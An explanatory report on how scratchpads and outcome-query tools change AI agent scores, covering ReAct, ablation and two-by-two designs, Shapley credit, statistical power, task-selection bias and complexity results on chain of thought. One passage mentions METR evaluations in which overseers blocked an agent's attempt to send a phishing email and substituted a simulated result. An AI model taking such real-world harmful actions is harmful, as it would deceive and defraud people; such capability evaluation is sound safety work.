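# Scratchpads and Outcome-Query Tools in AI Agents: Measuring What a Model Can Do With and Without Them

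## Models, scratchpads, tools and scaffolds

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to ordinary software that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. Evaluators often provide aids, such as scratchpads and outcome queries, when they test agents on tasks with many steps. A scratchpad is a place where the model writes intermediate steps that are not part of its answer or action. An outcome query is a request to outside software to predict the result of an action without carrying it out.

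A model that can get through a maze with a scratchpad and an outcome-query tool may fail without them. The score with both aids measures scaffolded performance, which is the performance of the model and its scaffold together. The scaffold, or harness, is everything around the model that shapes its work, such as prompts, tools, memory and control code. The score without the aids is closer to a measure of unaided capability, meaning what the model can do once the experimenter has removed a stated list of aids. The list matters because a model without a query tool may still have a scratchpad. Experimenters separate the components' contributions by removing one at a time and measuring the change in score, a method called ablation.

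### From one token to a working agent

Models read and write text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. How the text is split into tokens can affect the task. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) put spaces between the digits of their addition problems so that each digit would be a separate token.

The network runs once over the text so far to produce each token. This run, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the next pass begins. The network has a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation it can do in a single pass. Writing tokens before the answer gives the model more passes.

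The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. Tool definitions, reasoning and tool calls count toward it along with the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*. The model Nye and colleagues used had a window of 1,024 tokens, with at most 512 for its own output, so they scored human-written Python programs on only the 212 of 500 test tasks whose worked steps would fit. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, now recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so an event from three steps ago can influence the next token only if some text about it is still in the window.

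*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a report from the evaluation group METR, describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent. A scaffolding program sends the model a prompt with a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and the types of action available. The model may write some reasoning about what to do next, and then writes an action. The program parses that text and executes the action, for instance by running a command, steering a browser or passing a subtask to a second agent. It then appends the reasoning, the action and the result to the prompt, which the model reads at the start of the next step. When the prompt became too long for the context window, the simplest METR agent dropped its earliest actions.

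The same model can be used in several agents. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from three language models and three scaffolding programs. They warned that their results set no upper bound on the risk from any of the models, because better prompts, better tools or further training might produce a stronger agent.

### Two meanings of "base model"

In that warning, Kinniment and colleagues use "base model" for the model inside the agent. These were versions of GPT-4 and Claude, which their developers had trained to refuse unethical requests. People who train models often use the phrase more strictly, for a model that has learned to predict text and has had no later training in following instructions or reasoning at length. To keep the two senses apart, this report uses *underlying model* for the fixed, trained language model inside a system, whatever its training and whatever surrounds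 it, and *pretrained-only model* for a base model in the strict sense.

The early scratchpad studies started from pretrained-only models. Nye and colleagues used models trained on web documents and dialogue, and in most experiments trained them further on the task at hand. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted Google's PaLM-540B with its weights frozen and called it their base model, a term that fits here in both senses.

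Recent agent studies tend to start from a model that has had a great deal of training after pretraining. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) compared several scaffolds around the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2, always with its built-in reasoning mode off. The model's developers had already trained it with reinforcement learning, some of it aimed at reasoning, and this training was the same in every comparison. With a single plain prompt, the model solved 15.5% of the puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few examples. That figure measures the underlying model without aids, but it is weak evidence of how a pretrained-only model would score.

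### Origins: *Show Your Work* and *ReAct*

The term "scratchpad," as used here, comes from Nye and colleagues, who trained models to write out the intermediate steps of an algorithm before the answer. For 29 + 57, the model would write the sum of the last digits and the carry, then the sum of the tens, and then 86. The researchers trained on sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain model size, models with the scratchpad learned to add, and they kept improving with size on sums of nine and ten digits. Models trained on answers alone failed even at the largest size tested.

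A year later Yao and colleagues brought written reasoning into the agent loop. An agent has a set of permitted actions, *A*. ReAct adds to it the space of language, *L*, so that the enlarged set is *Â* = *A* ∪ *L*. A step taken from *L* is a "thought". It leaves the environment as it was and returns no observation. Its whole effect is on the context:

*c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ)

Here *c*ₜ is the model's context at step *t*, and *â*ₜ is the new thought. The model interleaves commands that reach the outside world with sentences that only change its context for the next step.

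Yao and colleagues tested whether the thoughts mattered by deleting them from the worked examples in the prompt and keeping the actions. On ALFWorld, a text game of household errands, the best prompt with thoughts succeeded in 71% of games and the best without them in 45%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, thoughts raised the score much less, from 25.7% to 27.4%. Written reasoning without tools scored higher than both, at 29.4%.

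Researchers disagree about why ReAct helps. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ReAct succeeds on tasks such as ALFWorld because the examples in the prompt closely resemble the test problem, not because it interleaves thoughts with actions. If that is right, the ALFWorld gap is weak evidence that the thoughts themselves help. The format spread anyway, and the METR loop is a variant of it.

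### Four places to write

The simplest scratchpad is the answer itself, when the model works through the problem in the same text as its conclusion. This is known as chain of thought. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses "scratchpad" only for a workspace whose stored results later steps reuse. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because later steps can use any text still in the context window. In its broad sense, "scratchpad" covers both chain of thought and such workspaces.

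Native reasoning is step-by-step text that developers have trained a model to produce before it answers. In Claude models, this text comes in separate blocks before the answer and can also appear between tool calls, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Thinking*. Developers can turn reasoning off on some models; OpenAI's guide, for example, lists an effort level called "none". Claude Opus 5.5 rejects requests to disable thinking, and Claude Opus 5 rejects them only at its two highest effort levels. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, developers can turn off the reasoning before the answer, but the model still writes progress notes between tool calls. An experimenter who wants a condition with no written reasoning therefore has to choose a model that allows it.

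A "think" tool is a tool whose only input is a thought written by the model. Software logs the thought and the task continues. Anthropic promoted the idea in a March 2025 post, and Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, reproduced the definition, which consists of a name, a description and one text field, and commented that the tool "does nothing at all". Any benefit comes from letting the model write in the middle of a task, after a tool result has added new information. Anthropic later added a note to its post recommending native reasoning instead in most cases. Docker's *Think Tool*, the documentation of a similar product, also describes the tool as unnecessary for models with native reasoning. Docker's version logs each thought but also returns all the thoughts so far on every call, and these can outgrow the context window.

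A notes file outlasts the context window. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model can create, update and delete files that persist between sessions, and read them on demand. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes how each session of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, starts with a fresh context window but keeps the model's own earlier notes. Native reasoning can be much shorter-lived. OpenAI's guide shows reasoning tokens being discarded after each turn of a conversation, while Anthropic's newer models keep them by default and its older ones do not.

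Any of these scratchpads can be private, but the term means little unless a study specifies who cannot read the scratchpad. That may be the user, an opponent in a game, or another agent in the same system. Docker's tool shows the user nothing and separates thoughts by agent and conversation, but it can store the raw text in a database that the operator can open. Experimenters usually keep such a record too. Commercial native reasoning is hidden from experimenters as well. OpenAI withholds the raw tokens and offers a summary. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason. Anthropic returns a summary written by a different model, or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy that developers can send back but cannot read. Outside researchers can tell from the bill how much a model wrote, but not which steps it took.

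### Tools that act, fetch, compute or predict

A tool call is a structured request from the model that outside software carries out, returning the result as text. Some calls change the environment, such as the command to take a sheet of paper in the game ALFWorld. Others retrieve information. The Wikipedia interface in ReAct had a search command that returned the first five sentences of an article and a lookup command that found the next sentence containing a given string. Other calls compute, as when an agent runs a few lines of Python to multiply large numbers. In an outcome query, the model names a possible action and receives its predicted result without changing the environment.

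These labels fit single calls better than whole tools, since one command line can delete a file, look up a date or do a sum. The distinction between computing and predicting needs the most care, because a calculator's result follows from the model's input, while an outcome query may use rules or hidden facts of the environment that the model can't otherwise access. In that case, a higher score with the query enabled reflects extra information as well as saved effort.

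Yao and colleagues gave their agents no outcome queries, so an agent found out where a move led by making it. In the METR tests, human overseers sometimes blocked an action with real-world effects, such as sending a phishing email, and wrote a simulated result in its place. This resembles an outcome query, but an agent can still choose a different action after a query. In the METR tests, the agent had already committed to the action, and its history listed the action as done.

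### One turn on an icy grid

Suppose an agent moves one square at a time on the grid below. It stands on B2 and has to reach the goal on D3.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | wall | floor | floor | floor |
| **2** | floor | agent | wall | floor |
| **3** | wall | floor (hidden ice) | floor | goal |
| **4** | floor | pit | floor | floor |

Walking into a wall wastes a turn. An agent that steps onto ice keeps sliding in the same direction until it reaches ordinary floor, a wall or the pit. Falling into the pit ends the run. The model's map shows the walls, the pit and the goal. The model is told in its instructions that some squares are icy, but not which ones.

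Without aids, the model reads the map and writes only a move. The goal lies roughly east, so it might write "east", hit the wall at C2 and lose a turn.

Given a scratchpad, the model can write that C2 is a wall, that the southern route through B3 and C3 takes three moves, and that the northern route through B1, C1, D1 and D2 takes five. It then moves south, slides across B3 and falls into the pit, even though its reasoning about the map was correct. If it reasoned more cautiously, it would note that B3 is directly above the pit and might be icy, and would take the longer northern route, but it still could not determine by writing whether B3 is icy.

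With an outcome query but no scratchpad, the model submits "south" and learns that the agent would end up in the pit. It then submits "west", learns that the agent would arrive safely on A2, and moves west into a dead end. Both results are true, but each covers a single move, and the model has nowhere to work out what comes after. The queries and their results do stay in the context window, so the model still has some written record without a scratchpad.

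With both the scratchpad and the query tool, the model writes out the two routes and queries the first step of the shorter one. The result shows a pit, so the model crosses that route off and queries "north". The result shows that the agent would reach B1, so the model moves there, which leaves the agent four moves from the goal.

A real model might behave differently. A strong model may pick the northern route without writing anything, and a weak one may query "south", read about the pit and still go south. The tool can also be less helpful. If the ice caused a slide only one time in three, a query might return a probability or the result of just one simulated attempt. In the second case, a safe result would be a poor reason to step onto B3.

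## How to design an on/off experiment

On the icy grid, the agent failed to find a safe route with either aid alone but found one with both. Comparing only the agent with both aids to the agent with neither would show a gain, but not which aid produced it. A two-by-two design avoids this problem by running the same tasks under four conditions: neither aid, scratchpad only, tool only, and both.

### Gains and interaction

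Suppose an agent has these success rates in the four conditions. The numbers are invented.

| | Tool off | Tool on |
|---|---|---|
| **Scratchpad off** | 20% | 30% |
| **Scratchpad on** | 35% | 60% |

Each aid has two gains, one with the other aid off and one with it on. The scratchpad adds 15 points when the tool is off (35 − 20) and 30 points when the tool is on (60 − 30). The tool adds 10 points without the scratchpad and 25 points with it.

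The interaction is the difference between an aid's two gains:

interaction = both − scratchpad only − tool only + neither = 60 − 35 − 30 + 20 = 15 points

The result is the same for either aid, since 30 − 15 and 25 − 10 are both 15. A positive interaction means each aid helps more when the other is present. This happened on the icy grid, where the agent used its written plan to choose which move to query. A negative interaction means the aids overlap or interfere with each other.

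Removing one aid at a time from the full system would show a loss of 30 points without the scratchpad and 25 without the tool. Those losses total 55 points, although the two aids together add only 40. Adding one aid at a time to the bare agent would show a gain of 15 points from the scratchpad and 10 from the tool, or 25 in total. Neither total equals 40 because removal counts the 15-point interaction between the aids twice and addition leaves it out.

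The interaction also depends on how much room the tasks leave for improvement. If the bare agent solved 80% of the tasks and each aid alone brought it to 95%, the two together could reach at most 100%, so the interaction would be −10 points or lower however well the aids worked together. Tasks that are almost impossible can also hide a gain, because every condition scores near zero.

### Splitting the credit

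To give each aid a single number, an experimenter can average its gain over both orders of adding the aids:

scratchpad's credit = ½ × [(35 − 20) + (60 − 30)] = 22.5 points

tool's credit = ½ × [(30 − 20) + (60 − 35)] = 17.5 points

The credits add up to the full 40 points. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It gives each aid half of the interaction. The four scores are more informative than the credits, which don't show on their own whether the aids worked together.

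The same calculation works for more than two parts, but the number of conditions doubles with each added part. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) ran all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts, which included a search tool and instructions to reason in a set format. For agents with many tools, *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) estimated each tool's credit from a random sample of the possible subsets.

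Four of Liu's conditions form a two-by-two test of written reasoning and a tool. The table gives F1 scores on 100 HotpotQA questions for two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The interactions are calculated with the formula above.

| Model | Neither | Reasoning only | Tool only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
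| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.047 | 0.099 | 0.284 | 0.217 | −0.119 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.369 | 0.391 | +0.023 |

With reasoning instructions added to the tool, the small model scored lower than with the tool alone and the large model scored slightly higher, but each score in the table comes from a single run of the 100 questions. When Liu repeated the two tool conditions on the small model with ten random seeds, the averages were 0.233 for the tool alone and 0.215 for both, a gap that chance could easily produce. Another problem is that the tool setting also included the command for submitting an answer, so agents without the tool had no set way to answer. Liu acknowledges that this partly explains their very low scores.

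The tool's credit therefore covers both the search function and the permission to answer. *SkillShapley* (2026) describes more generally how removing one part of a workflow may make the whole workflow collapse when its parts depend closely on one another. A part may then receive a large credit only because the others couldn't run without it. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping the answer command in every condition and turning only the search commands on and off.

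A component's credit also depends on which other components are in the scaffold. The reasoning instructions get a credit of about −0.01 when averaged over the four small-model conditions above, but +0.028 in Liu's average over all 32 combinations.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, found even larger swings in a six-party bargaining game. They switched four parts of the prompt on and off in all 16 combinations and played 20 games with each. For GPT-4o mini, removing the planning instructions raised the share of games ending in an acceptable deal from 5% to 35% with one combination of the other three parts, and lowered it from 55% to 25% with another. Averaged over all eight such combinations, planning changed the share by about one percentage point. With so few games per combination, chance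 could account for much of this variation. Still, an experimenter who tested planning with only one combination could have reported a large benefit or a large harm.

### Absent, optional and forced access

When a tool is switched on, the experimenter also has to decide whether the model may use it or must use it. If access is absent, the prompt doesn't mention the tool. If access is optional, the prompt describes the tool and the model decides when to call it. If access is forced, the instructions require a call before every action, or the scaffold makes the call itself. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested a simulator as a tool at all three levels of access.

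Comparing optional with absent access measures the value of offering the tool, which depends partly on how well the model chooses when to call it. This is the relevant comparison for developers deciding whether to include the tool in a product. Comparing forced with absent access measures the value of calling the tool every time, including any harm from unnecessary calls, though the model can still ignore the result. If the model scores higher with forced access than with optional access, it probably calls the tool too rarely when given the choice. If it scores lower, the extra calls may waste turns or distract it.

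Suppose the model calls an optional tool at least once in a share *u* of its runs. The gain from access is then an average over the runs with a call and the runs without one:

gain from access = *u* × (gain in runs with a call) + (1 − *u*) × (gain in runs without a call)

If access changes nothing in runs where the tool goes unused, the last term is zero:

gain from access = usage rate × gain where the tool is used

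In the invented example, the tool added 10 points without the scratchpad and 25 points with it. If the model called the tool in 40% of the runs without the scratchpad and in every run with it, the gain in the runs where it used the tool was 25 points in both conditions (10 ÷ 0.4 and 25 ÷ 1). The whole 15-point interaction would then come from the model calling the tool more often, not from making better use of the results. To check this, the experimenter needs a log of the calls as well as the scores.

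Within the optional condition, comparing runs where the model called the tool with runs where it didn't would not give the same number. A model may call the tool mainly on hard tasks, so runs with a call score lower even if every call helps. The absent condition is needed to measure how the model performs on those same tasks without the tool.

The assumption behind the short formula can fail, because a tool's description takes up space in the context and may contain hints. On the icy grid, the description of a tool for predicting slides suggests that slides matter, so the model might choose the northern route without making a query. Conditions where the tool is available but the model never calls it provide a direct check on the assumption. GPT-5 never called the simulator on the visual questions used by Qian and colleagues, yet its accuracy on each of the four question sets changed by about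 one point when the tool was available. A change that small may be noise, but a large change without any calls would show that the description alone had an effect.

### What to hold fixed

Switching on an aid tends to change other things that can affect the success rate. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) lists extra guidance, spending on inference, constraints on the agent's actions, and chances to repair mistakes. For a fair comparison, experimenters keep these the same across conditions or report how they differed.

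All conditions should use the same dated version of the model, from the same provider, with the same setting for native reasoning. Moghe and Chin used one provider for DeepSeek V3.2 and disabled automatic switching to others. They also kept the same 400 puzzles, grid format and scoring code throughout. If a provider might update a model during the experiment, alternating between conditions is safer than finishing one before starting the next.

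The task wording has to differ between conditions because the model needs instructions for using the aid, but only those instructions should change. Even small changes in wording can affect the results. Liu wrote three versions of the component instructions with the same meaning, ranked six configurations under each, and found that the rankings agreed only weakly, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.49. The tool alone beat the full five-part scaffold under all three versions, so that result is more trustworthy than the exact order of the six. An experimenter can run several wordings of each condition to see which differences hold across them.

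The sampling temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. Setting it to zero makes repeated runs more alike, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this if the only goal is to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers one true/false question correctly 70% of the time and another 30%. At temperature zero, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. Its answers no longer vary between runs, but its scores differ more between questions, so the average over a sample of questions can become less precise. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero also moves the expected score from 67% to 75%. It is better to test every condition at the temperature of interest and run each task several times.

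Budgets of tokens, turns and money are harder to equalise. Suppose a run on the icy grid allows eight turns and the agent takes the five-move northern route. If queries count as turns, an agent that checks each move before making it runs out of turns after four moves and fails. If queries don't count, it reaches the goal but calls the model ten times, while an agent without the tool would need only five calls. Either rule is defensible, but they measure different things, so the report should state which one was used.

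Equal token limits don't guarantee equal cost, because the model may reread a long context after each query and providers charge for that input. A strict limit can also make the aid being tested less effective. Liu allowed four steps per question and at most 256 new tokens per step, so any written reasoning had to fit within that limit along with the action. The reasoning instructions might have worked better with a larger limit.

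### Token-matched and dummy-tool controls

Agents may spend different amounts even when their limits are the same. In one ablation, Moghe and Chin removed the think tool from the stage of their scaffold that writes a program to solve the puzzle. The share of puzzles solved within two guesses fell from 57.5% to 51.75%, and the cost per puzzle fell from $0.25 to $0.17. Moghe and Chin point out that removing the tool cannot show whether the benefit came from writing more tokens or from having a separate place to write them. The "off" condition also still allowed written reasoning in the other fields of the agent's tool calls.

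A control with an equal token budget tests whether a scratchpad helps only because the agent produces more output. The agent without the scratchpad uses the same number of tokens in another way, such as making several separate attempts and submitting the most common answer. If the agent with the scratchpad still scores higher, extra output alone doesn't explain the gain. If the scores are equal, the scratchpad may be no better than other ways of using the same tokens. The experimenter should match the number of tokens the agents actually use, since an agent may stop far below its limit.

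Liu ran a related control on prompt length, comparing real scaffold parts with meaningless padding of the same length. Averaged over three seeds, two real parts scored 0.198 and their padding 0.031, while four real parts scored 0.177 and their padding 0.024. So a longer prompt alone didn't help. The control is weaker evidence about why extra parts sometimes hurt, because the padding replaced the useful parts. To test whether length causes the harm, an experimenter would add padding to the agent that already has the search tool.

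A dummy tool serves a similar purpose for outcome queries. It has the real tool's name, description and input format, but returns a neutral message such as "no prediction available". An agent with the dummy still reads the description, stops to name a move before making it, and gets an extra turn to think. If its score rises as much as with the real tool, the predictions did not cause the gain. If only the real tool helps, the hint in the description and the pause are unlikely explanations. The pause is worth testing because Moghe and Chin's think tool helped even though it brought in no outside information.

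A model may soon stop calling a dummy tool that never returns an answer, or may repeat the same call until it runs out of turns. Requiring the same number of calls to the real and dummy tools makes the comparison cleaner, but it tests forced rather than optional access. A dummy that returns false predictions instead measures how much the model relies on the tool's output, and can lower the score below the no-tool level.

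What replaces a removed part can change the conclusion. *Agents that Matter* (2026) reports that removing one agent from a system of several cooperating agents lowered the success rate in 91% of cases. Keeping the agent but replacing its model had much smaller effects, 46% of which were positive. The two tests measure different things: how much the system depends on having the role filled at all, and how much it depends on which model fills it.

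### How many tasks and runs

Suppose an experimenter tests two conditions on separate sets of *n* tasks, with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The standard error of the difference is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

With 100 tasks per condition and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between conditions is about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, in each direction. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many tasks.

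Interactions are harder to measure than gains because they combine the noise of four scores. With 100 separate tasks in each condition of the invented example, the interaction would be 15 points with an interval of about ±18, so the experimenter couldn't rule out that the two aids work independently. The experimenter would need about 290 tasks per condition to detect an interaction of that size four times out of five.

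Running the same tasks in every condition helps a great deal. Some tasks are easy and others hard whatever the aids, and comparing results task by task cancels much of that variation. Miller gives the standard error for paired scores as

√( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × *r* )

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores and *r* is the correlation between them across tasks. At a correlation of 0.5, the ±14 points above shrink to about ±10.

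The paired bootstrap estimates this uncertainty directly from the results. For 400 tasks, software draws 400 at random, putting each one back so it can be drawn again. It keeps each task's results from both conditions together and calculates the difference between the two success rates. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Moghe and Chin used this method for the think tool and found a loss of 5.75 points, with an interval from 2.50 to 9.00. If they had treated the two conditions as separate sets of 400 puzzles, the formula above would have given an interval of roughly −1 to 13, and they could not have ruled out zero loss.

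A model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, and running each task several times reduces this noise. It doesn't reduce the noise from which tasks happen to be in the test. In an example by Miller, where the model's chances of solving the tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third. Four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Ten runs of 20 tasks give 200 results but only 20 independent tasks, so an analysis that treats all 200 results as independent will produce too narrow a confidence interval.

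*evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, warns that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. A simple check is to run one condition twice and analyse the results as if they came from different conditions. If the analysis often finds an effect where none exists, its intervals are too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind.

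### Ten games per condition

Long agent tasks are expensive, and studies often run very few of them. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on Slay the Spire 2, a card game with hundreds of decisions per run. The scaffold drew on a library of written strategy guides, adding them to the prompt when the game reached a situation they covered. At the lowest difficulty, the agent won 3 of 10 games without the scaffold's aids and 6 of 10 with the guides.

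The observed win rate doubled with the aids, but the 95% intervals run from 11% to 60% without them and from 31% to 83% with them. Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.37. If the aids made no difference and the nine wins had fallen at random among the 20 games, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time. The data are compatible with both a large benefit and no benefit. Cheng and colleagues call the result "directional" and do not claim statistical significance.

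The agent that won three games also had different prompts from the guided agent, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the guides. With the guided agent's prompts but no guides, the agent won 4 of 10 games. It is fairer to compare those 4 wins with the guided agent's 6, and the same test then gives a *p*-value of about 0.66.

An experimenter would need about 40 games per condition to detect a true difference between win rates of 30% and 60% four times out of five, and about 95 per condition for 40% against 60%. A run took around 80 minutes, so even the smaller experiment would need more than 100 hours of play. If the experimenter can fix the game's random seed, pairing runs that start from the same seed may reduce the number of games needed. Another option is to score partial progress, as Cheng and colleagues also did, although an aid that gets the agent further into the game doesn't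 necessarily help it win.

### Choosing the tasks

An experiment exaggerates the loss from removing an aid if it includes only tasks that the aided system has already solved. Experimenters sometimes select tasks this way, which seems efficient because a task that the system fails anyway can't reveal a loss. The exaggeration has two causes.

Testing the unaided agent only on tasks that the aided agent solved can exaggerate the aid's benefit, partly because of chance. Suppose an aid is useless and the agent has a 60% chance of solving each task with or without it. The experimenter runs the aided agent once and keeps only the tasks it solved, so its score on those tasks is 100%. The unaided agent then scores about 60% on them, and the useless aid appears to add 40 points. A second run of the aided agent on the same tasks would also score about 60%.

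Selecting only tasks that the aided agent solves also removes tasks on which the aid does harm, even if the agent gives the same result every time. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the aided agent solves 60 and the bare agent solves 20, with 15 solved by both. Over all tasks, removing the aid lowers the score by 40 points. The selection drops the five tasks that only the bare agent solves. On the 60 selected tasks, the aided agent scores 100% and the bare agent 25%, an apparent loss of 75 points. Selecting only tasks that the bare agent fails exaggerates the gain from adding the aid.

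Choosing a scaffold's settings on the test tasks has a milder effect of the same kind. Moghe and Chin compared 45 configurations on 400 puzzles to pick the settings of their main scaffold, then used the same puzzles for the ablations. Some of the winning configuration's lead may have been luck, which would make the loss from removing a part look larger. They acknowledge that a separate set of puzzles would have been cleaner, but they report that similar settings scored within a few points, so the bias is probably small.

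It is safest to fix the task list before running any condition and to report results on every task. If the experimenter needs tasks that the aided system can solve, they can use one set of runs to select the tasks and a fresh set to compare all four conditions. The fresh runs remove the error due to chance, but the result still applies only to tasks that the aided system tends to solve, where the aid is likely to matter more than on other tasks.

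## How written steps extend what a model can compute

An ablation can show that a scratchpad raises a score, but not why. Part of the reason is mathematical. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and for some problems, written steps let a transformer carry out computations that probably don't fit into a single forward pass.

### One pass through the layers

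In each layer of a transformer, every token has a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The layer updates each hidden state with information from earlier tokens, an operation called attention, and it can update all of them at the same time. A longer text therefore lets the model do more operations in parallel, but the fixed number of layers still limits how many it can do in sequence, with each operation using the result of the one before.

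Results move only upward through the layers. If the model works something out in the top layer, it can use the result in the lower layers only by writing it down as a token, which then passes through every layer from the bottom. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries only about 17 bits, but that is enough for a digit or a position on a grid. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that without written steps, a transformer's depth limits how many operations it can do one after another. With *T* written steps, that number can rise to *T*.

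### Five cups and a ball

Suppose five cups stand in a row at positions 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup at position 2. Someone swaps two cups at a time, six times in all, and the model has to name the ball's final position. With a scratchpad, it can write down the ball's position after each swap.

| Swap | Positions swapped | Written state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 5 | ball at 5 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | ball at 5 |
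| 3 | 4 and 5 | ball at 4 |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | ball at 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | ball at 1 |
| 6 | 1 and 5 | ball at 5 |

For each line, the model reads the last state, finds the next swap and writes the new state. Sixty swaps would need sixty lines, but each line would take the same small amount of work.

A model that answers at once has to process all the swaps in one pass. If it followed the ball one swap per layer, it would run out of layers on a long game. It could use fewer layers by combining neighbouring swaps in parallel. The first two swaps together send position 1 to 3, 2 to 5, 3 to 1 and 5 to 2, and leave 4 unchanged. The model needs the combined move for all five positions because it hasn't yet computed where the ball will be when a later pair of swaps begins. Six swaps become three combined moves, then two, then one, which sends position 2 to 5.

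This takes three rounds for six swaps and ten rounds for a thousand. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays the same. With four cups or fewer, mathematical shortcuts make a fixed number of parallel rounds enough for a game of any length. Nobody knows such a shortcut for five cups, and Li and colleagues note a widespread conjecture that none exists.

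### The formal results

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the work of solving them grows with *n*, the length of the input. Growth is polynomial if it stays within some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary program can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve at every input length. A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, so a circuit of fixed depth finishes in a fixed number of parallel rounds. The gates may compute AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

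If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores each number in about log *n* bits, where *n* is the number of input tokens, it can solve only problems in TC⁰ when it answers at once. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the usual proof, which replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit and stacks the circuits for all the layers. Since the number of layers doesn't depend on *n*, the depth of the whole circuit doesn't either. The circuits use MAJORITY gates because attention averages over many tokens.

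Written steps raise this limit. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng et al., 2023) shows that transformers can solve a modular arithmetic problem with written steps that they probably can't solve without them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the gain depends on the number of steps.

| Written steps | Problems the transformer can solve |
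|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need about log *n* bits of working memory |
| Proportional to *n* | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading of the input, such as the cup game, and some harder ones |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P |

In the proof of the last row, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The written text serves as the machine's memory, with each token recording one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the current position, the transformer adds up the past moves, looks for the latest token that records a write there and reads the symbol from it.

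Li and colleagues reached a similar result under different assumptions. They fixed the number of bits per number and let the length of the hidden states grow with log *n*. Such a transformer with *T* written steps can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can.

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, although most theorists expect it to be. If the two classes were the same, the first and last rows of the table would no longer prove an advantage for written steps. With a fixed number of bits, the advantage doesn't depend on a conjecture, because a transformer that answers at once is then limited to fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuits without MAJORITY gates, which can't compute a majority.

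### What the theorems leave open about trained models

The limits on a single pass are about solving a problem at every input length, so they don't predict failure on a particular short problem. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, has 64 layers. Even if it needed several layers for each round of combining swaps, it might be able to combine a thousand swaps in one pass.

The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge this, and their construction also uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered architecture. A polynomial number of steps can also be too many in practice. Their method for deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links takes on the order of *n*² steps for an input of *n* tokens, or about a million steps for 1,000 tokens.

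To test whether small transformers could learn to use written steps, Li and colleagues trained them on large amounts of artificial data for four tasks. One was modular addition, which fixed-depth circuits can do. The other three, including combining permutations as in the cup game, probably need sequential work. On those three, transformers without written steps needed many layers or failed altogether, while transformers with written steps succeeded once they had a few layers. These results agree with the theory, but the models that used written steps had been trained on each task with the right kind of steps.

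### Computation, memory or pattern

In the cup game, writing "ball at 4" could help in three ways. It lets the model run the result through all its layers again, which adds sequential computation. It also serves as external memory that attention can access later. Finally, it continues the familiar pattern of a worked solution, which may steer the model towards a correct answer even if the individual steps contribute little. Li and colleagues cite two studies from 2022 in which worked examples with incorrect reasoning still improved answers, suggesting that the pattern alone has some effect.

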